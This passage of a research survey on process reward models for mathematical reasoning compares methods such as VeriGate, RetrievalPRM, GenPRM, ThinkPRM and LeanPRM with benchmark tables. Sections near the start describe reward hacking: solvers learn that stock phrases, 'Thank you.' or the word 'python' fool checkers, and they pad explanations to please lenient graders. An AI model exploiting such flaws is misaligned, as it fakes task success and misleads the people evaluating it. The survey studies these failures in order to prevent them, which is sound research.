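VeriGate uses the PRM only for these problems. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone decides the reward. Compared with answer checks alone, this raised the small solver's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8% and the larger solver's from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal, Liu and Huang report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but they averaged the relative gains from each benchmark, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low scores.

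Restricting when the PRM applies made the biggest difference. It raised the small solver's accuracy on MATH500 from 14.2% to 39.6% when the reward was the product of the PRM's step scores. VeriGate also gives each step its own credit, which raised accuracy to 41.6%. Without the restriction, VeriGate scored 34.0%.

The PRM can still reward a trick on the problems where it does apply. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any distortion that shifts or rescales all the credits for a problem equally. But a new trick appears in only some of the solutions at first, so those solutions can gain from it.

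Another option is to phase the PRM out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used both step scores and an outcome reward to train a video-editing model. After 30 updates, the step scores kept rising while the outcome got worse. Reducing the step scores' weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. However, the resulting model averaged 0.568 across three types of task, barely above the 0.559 of a model trained without step scores.

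### Which errors do the most damage?

A reward model's error rate poorly predicts how much harm it will do in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a Qwen solver went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

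Wrong acceptances that the solver can trigger at will are much more harmful. In another study, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the solver's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a solver trained with a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the solver didn't learn to use it. Most of this research concerns answer checkers rather than PRMs, but Qwen's PRM had the same kind of weakness, since the stock sentence that fooled it was easy to write and reliably earned full marks.

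Occasional use of a perfect checker may not be enough. In the arithmetic experiments, using it every ten steps helped with the milder failures, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps. PURE's answer checks on a tenth of the problems might therefore fail to stop a trick that is easier to learn.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared lenient and strict checkers directly. They trained models with about four billion parameters to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out the true reasons, so they could measure the real quality of every explanation during training.

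One lenient checker's average score ended at 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The solver had learned to cite too many reasons, in one case eight when only three mattered. Lenient checkers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misranking that reached the solver. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size.

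Checkers that gave the wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little harm. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often a checker scores the worse of two outputs higher. For a PRM, the test would need to include empty and evasive solutions as well as ordinary mistakes. ProcessBench contains only genuine attempts at the problems, so it wouldn't reveal whether a PRM gives a high score to "Thank you."

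### Updating the PRM along with the solver

A PRM could also keep learning as the solver changes. Gupta and Joshi report that the team behind a method called PRIME found that a fixed PRM becomes less accurate during reinforcement learning. PRIME therefore updates its PRM throughout, using final answers as labels. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a solver trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, close to the 48.3% for the solver they trained with answer checks alone. Different teams trained the two solvers, so this is only weak evidence about the value of updating.

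For each batch of problems, *rePIRL* (2026) updates the PRM on expert solutions and the solver's latest attempts, then uses the new PRM's scores to train the solver. To reduce reward hacking, it averages the step-by-step rewards when updating the PRM instead of summing them.

This resembles APRM's game, with the solver in the generator's place. The PRM trains on the tricks the solver is actually learning, whereas APRM's generator has to produce them in advance. But PRIME and *rePIRL* rely on final answers, so, like Monte Carlo labelling, they can miss bad steps that lead to the right answer.

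APRM's generator probably didn't prepare its PRM for the worst tricks described here. The oracle's limits on length and similarity would normally exclude "Thank you." or an empty solution, and a stock opening sentence contains no false claim for the oracle to detect. Neither Juneja and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues, who developed SPC, report training a solver on their model's scores alone, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes a PRM safe to use as the only reward.

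## What else widens the range of errors a reward model can catch?

Adversarial training generates mistakes for a PRM to learn from. Other methods give the PRM more information when it judges a step, have it reason before giving a verdict, or make it cheaper to label the mistakes that solvers already make.

### Showing the PRM similar problems

Zhu and colleagues built RetrievalPRM to give a PRM relevant examples at test time. It first searches labelled solutions from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd for the questions most similar to the new one, then searches the solutions to those questions for steps like the one under review. The PRM reads these examples and their labels before it judges the step.

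Searching for questions first avoids misleading matches between steps. Two steps can look alike but be unrelated, for example when the letter p stands for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

Zhu and colleagues trained versions with and without each kind of example. The table shows their first-error F1 on ProcessBench.

| Examples shown | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
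|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The largest gain from retrieval, 9.0 points, was on GSM8K's school problems. The PRM was trained only on PRM800K, which has no GSM8K problems, but the retrieval collection includes many among its Math-Shepherd examples. Retrieval therefore seems to help most when the collection covers problems missing from the training data. The gain on Omni-MATH, an olympiad benchmark, was still 6.4 points, although the collection has no dedicated olympiad set.

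Retrieval can't supply an example of an error that nobody has labelled. The search also compares the meaning of sentences, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that two problems with similar wording may need different mathematics.

### Naming the error before scoring the step

PathFinder-PRM, the model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, scores each step in two passes. The first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a slip in algebra, and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps. The second uses those predictions to score the step.

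The model reached a PRMScore of 67.7 on PRMBench, against 65.5 for Qwen's seven-billion-parameter PRM. Naming the error explains only part of its success, as the average F1 on ProcessBench shows:

| Training data | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| PRM800K and about 50,000 solutions by a Mistral model | 67.6 | 69.5 |

Adding mistakes from a second, weaker solver helped more than naming the errors did, but adding more of these mistakes didn't help further. The two-pass model scored 68.8 with 200,000 Mistral solutions.

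Naming errors also did little to help PRMs catch the types they most often miss. With the larger training set, the second pass raised the PRMScore from 62.6 to 68.7 on contradictions and from 68.7 to 75.0 on overconfident falsehoods. The score rose only from 61.0 to 61.7 on missing conditions, and it fell from 57.9 to 52.1 on redundancy.

The paper also reports that PathFinder-PRM guides search better, with an average accuracy of 48.3% against 46.8% for the Qwen PRM. The whole lead comes from one of the six benchmarks, College MATH, where PathFinder-PRM scored 55.0% and the Qwen PRM 39.0%. On the other five, the Qwen PRM averaged 48.3% and PathFinder-PRM 46.9%. The Qwen PRM's scores came from another team's paper, so the College MATH tests may have differed.

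### Reasoning before the verdict

GenPRM and ThinkPRM are critics, which write an analysis before they judge a step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GenPRM to also write a short Python program, run it, and take the output into account.

Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems. They estimated the chance of success before and after each step, and counted the step as correct if the chance after it was at least 80% of the chance before. They then discarded every solution in which a language model judge disagreed with any label, which removed about half of the solutions.

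GenPRM, with seven billion parameters, scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the same data without the written analysis scored 60.0. A majority vote over eight analyses raised GenPRM's score to 80.5, above the 78.3 of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. Most of this performance came from reasoning in words. A version trained only to reason in words scored 78.8 with eight votes, and one trained only to write and run code scored 69.6.

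The extra accuracy requires more compute every time the critic runs. On a set of AMC problems, Zhao and colleagues found that with a small compute budget, it was better to sample more solutions and take a majority vote. GenPRM was worth using only with a larger budget.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested whether this kind of critic also works outside maths. They started from models that already reason at length and had one of them check solutions from PRM800K. For training, they kept 1,000 analyses whose verdicts matched the human label on every step, which used about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained an ordinary PRM from the same starting model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set.

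Both models then chose among several solutions to each of 86 PhD-level physics questions and 200 programming problems. ThinkPRM led by 8 points in physics (about seven questions) and 4.5 points in programming (about nine problems). The ordinary PRM's accuracy in physics dropped sharply when it had 32 solutions to choose from, possibly because the larger set included more of the mistakes it misses.

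These tests are small but cover a larger shift than most PRMs have faced. The starting model could already reason about physics, so the results don't show that 8,000 labels are enough to teach a model to check it. Some of the training only corrected how the models responded. Before training, they often repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, or solved the problem instead of checking the solution. The smallest model's F1 on the hardest parts of ProcessBench rose by more than 70 points.

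Khalifa and colleagues also tried selecting training analyses only by whether the verdict on the whole solution was correct, without using step labels. This gave them almost twice as many analyses, but the critic trained on them was much worse at guiding a solver. They also noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked one step wrong, it was more likely to reject later steps.

### Training without step labels

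*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a critic to label every step and then the whole solution, but rewards it only for the final verdict. The critic should learn to check steps if it has to do so to reach the right verdict. If it can instead solve the problem itself and compare answers, inaccurate step labels won't reduce its reward.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* doesn't use correct answers either. It places a plus or minus sign after each step and measures how strongly a language model expects each sign. Suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.40 after the four steps of a solution. The score for a first error at step 3 is then

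0.95 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.60

The score for no error is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.10, so an error at step 3 is the better guess. The method scores several solutions together, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It trains a PRM to find the positions with the highest joint score.

The solutions came from PRM800K, without their labels. On ProcessBench, the PRM's F1 averaged about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. The gain was largest on olympiad problems, at about 13 points. But the PRM still scored well below the Qwen PRM trained on human labels, which reached 56.5. Any mistake that the language model consistently marks as correct will also be treated as correct in training.

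However, this unsupervised PRM worked better as a reward for training solvers than a PRM trained from the same model on PRM800K's human labels. Both were used with Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule and without answer checks. When a seven-billion-parameter Qwen maths solver was trained with the supervised PRM, training collapsed within 50 updates. Training with the unsupervised PRM finished without signs of reward hacking, and the solver averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when trained on answer checks.

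The protection is incomplete, since a general-purpose Qwen solver learned to exploit both PRMs. The paper doesn't establish why the unsupervised one resisted exploitation better. VeriGate also found that the PRM that is better at finding errors can be the worse reward, so error detection and resistance to reward hacking need separate tests.

### Letting a proof checker label the steps

The methods described so far rely on labels from people, Monte Carlo estimates or language models. A formal proof checker offers a stricter test. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had language models solve problems in formal notation, then used the programs Z3 and Isabelle to label 40,000 steps.

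Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". A solver correctly derives B, then derives C from B and "A implies B". C is true, but the checker labels the step wrong because it uses the wrong premise. The labelling rules in APRM and SPC seldom produce examples like this, in which a faulty argument leads to a true conclusion.

Training on these formal steps helped PRMs judge ordinary written maths. On ProcessBench, the chance that a Qwen-based PRM scored a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%. The training helped much less with choosing solutions. When the PRM picked one of seven solutions, average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 66.2%.

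Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues apply formal checking to proofs in ordinary language. Their method, LeanPRM, uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line:

1. A Claude model tries to prove a theorem, and writes each step both as a sentence and as Lean code. It gets no feedback from Lean.
2. Lean checks the code. If it all passes, a second model call confirms that the sentences match the code, and every step counts as correct.
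3. If a line fails, the second call decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It gets one chance to repair faulty code.
4. If the mathematics is wrong, the failing step and all later steps count as wrong.

The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs are wrong. The verifier trained on it takes only the sentences as input, so it runs without Lean.

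Wrong steps can contain clues to their labels even though the prompt includes no instruction to make a mistake. In one attempted proof of a theorem that requires a number larger than any given N, the proposed number is 1. The wrong step contains the phrase "the weak point of this attempted construction", referring to itself. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues filter out wrong steps with phrases that reveal the error, such as "does not follow", but their filter missed this one.

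The collection a theorem came from could also reveal whether its proof was labelled correct. About 93% of the wrong proofs are for theorems from the NuminaMath collection, while 75% of the correct ones are for theorems from Lean-Workbook. To stop the verifier from judging proofs by their collection, the team repeated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until correct and wrong proofs were equally common.

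### How noisy are LeanPRM's labels?

Lean can reject a step whose mathematics is correct. In one proof, a step correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the code referred to that fact in a form that Lean didn't accept.

To find out how often this happens, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 reread 99 proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong. They then had it judge 30 rejected steps from each of six error classes:

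| Reason recorded for the failure | Steps judged sound, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 |
| Misapplied theorem | 26 |
| Other problems with the code | 26 |
| Misused automatic proof tool | 23 |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 |

The team removed every proof whose first failure fell into one of the first four classes, about a third of the wrong proofs. This made the labels cleaner but also removed some real errors. Four of the 30 misapplied theorems were unsound, and these may resemble the error with Jensen's inequality that APRM missed.

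The last two classes were kept, although the judge considered 26 of those 60 steps sound. The true share of wrong labels could be lower, since language models often accept gaps in proofs. For example, when Claude Opus 5 checked a proof about products of whole numbers, it accepted an unjustified claim about pairing them and objected only to the next step. Nobody audited the other four classes of mathematical error.

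Labels of "correct" are reliable, but many steps labelled "wrong" may be sound, so training on these labels could make a verifier too strict. The same pipeline produced the held-out test, LeanPRM-Bench, which has 100 correct and 100 wrong proofs. If 43% of the wrong proofs had a sound step marked as their first error, a perfect verifier would match every label on at most about 157 of the 200 proofs, or 79%.

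### LeanPRM against PRM800K

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one version of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K. Both versions wrote out their reasoning, used the same reward and received 500 updates of 64 solutions each. This amounted to about three passes through LeanPRM and less than half a pass through PRM800K.

| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
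|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (every step labelled correctly) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench (first-error accuracy) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench (first-error F1) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench favours the LeanPRM verifier because the benchmark's proofs come from the same models as the verifier's training data, and its labels come from the same procedure. The other benchmarks test generalisation better because their solutions and labels come from other sources.

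The gain in balanced accuracy on IMO-GradingBench is probably the most persuasive, because the LeanPRM verifier must have become better at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. Rejecting more proofs at random would not have raised its balanced accuracy, since it would have lost as much accuracy on the correct proofs as it gained on the wrong ones.

It was only slightly better at choosing proofs. When it picked from 16 attempts at a problem, 35.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice.

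Learning to solve problems didn't produce the same gains. Training the model on NuminaMath problems with only a final-answer reward raised its own accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all four outside benchmarks.

How much training helps with planted errors depends on model size. A larger Qwen model, with eight billion parameters, scored 47.6 on PRMBench before learning from LeanPRM and only 48.0 afterwards. It still improved on IMO-GradingBench, from 58.4 to 67.2.

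The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels, because the two datasets also contain different kinds of solutions written by different models. To isolate the labels' effect, the team would have needed to train on the same proofs with labels from a language model judge, which they acknowledge they didn't do.

### Lost ability or a different standard?

On ProcessBench, the PRM800K verifier scored 8.1 points higher than the LeanPRM verifier. The LeanPRM verifier scored about the same as the untrained model, so the gap came from PRM800K improving performance rather than LeanPRM reducing it.

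Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in labelling. LeanPRM marks the first step that isn't justified, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Suppose step 3 states a true inequality without proof and step 6 contains a false calculation. A LeanPRM verifier should flag step 3, but ProcessBench would mark that answer wrong because its label is step 6.

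They counted 158, then 236, then 379 such early flags at three points in a longer training run. The last increase came within 50 updates of switching to the final LeanPRM data. The rise fits their explanation, but it could also occur if the verifier had learned from mislabelled steps to reject sound ones. Experts could check which explanation is right by reading the flagged steps. If the steps lack a justification, the standards differ, and if they are fully justified, the verifier is raising false alarms.

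Some of the verifier's successes also depend on what the benchmark counts as an error. One proof on LeanPRM-Bench defines S as the sum of some numbers, then stops before reaching its conclusion. The benchmark marks the definition as wrong because the proof is unfinished. A verifier from the longer run flagged the definition, while every other model accepted all 19 steps.

The same caution applies to the 9.7-point lead on Hard2Verify, because the benchmark's annotators also marked true but insufficiently justified steps as wrong. LeanPRM's standard is closer to theirs, so the strictness that lowered its score on ProcessBench may have raised it on Hard2Verify.

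### How these methods compare with adversarial training

| Method | Source of mistakes | Source of labels | Main extra cost | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRM | Generator | Comparison with a reference step | Training a second model | Problems, solvers, sciences |
| SPC | Generator | Whether a solver can still succeed | Training a second model, written critiques | Problems, solvers, long traces |
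| RetrievalPRM | Existing datasets | People, Monte Carlo | Search and longer prompts | Problems, solvers |
| PathFinder-PRM | Existing datasets | People, Monte Carlo, language model | Two passes per step | Problems, solvers, planted errors |
| GenPRM | Qwen solver | Monte Carlo, language model | Written analysis and code | Problems, solvers |
| ThinkPRM | PRM800K | People | Written analysis | Problems, solvers, physics, programming |
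| Unsupervised PRM | PRM800K | Language model's own expectations | About 30% more training time | Problems, solvers, training against the PRM |
| LeanPRM | Claude's failed proofs | Lean, language model | Writing proofs with a strong model, written analysis | Proofs by other models, planted errors |

LeanPRM has a clear advantage over APRM and SPC in catching unjustified assumptions, because Lean can reject a bad argument even when its conclusion is true. The advantage of adversarial training is that its generator can adapt to whatever the PRM currently misses, whereas LeanPRM is a static dataset whose mistakes all come from two Claude models.

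The methods' requirements are hard to compare because they arise at different stages. The unsupervised PRM took 5.5 hours to train on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for its supervised counterpart, and needs no more compute to use. ThinkPRM's largest model trained in under five hours on a single GPU, but it has to write an analysis of every solution it checks. Guided search and reinforcement learning multiply that computation many times over. LeanPRM needs no human labels, but it does need a model strong enough to write Lean code whose failures are informative about the mathematics.

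These methods can't be ranked on a common benchmark. APRM has no published ProcessBench score, and the scores for SPC and for Kamoi and colleagues' PRMs use measures other than first-error F1.

That measure is available for GenPRM (75.2), PathFinder-PRM (69.5) and RetrievalPRM (65.8), but they started from different models. The starting model strongly affects these scores. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model in the LeanPRM experiments scored 74.3 even untrained, so comparisons within each study are more informative. On ProcessBench, written analysis and code added 15.2 points to GenPRM's score, retrieval added 5.9 to RetrievalPRM's, and the two-pass method added 0.3 to 1.9 to PathFinder-PRM's.
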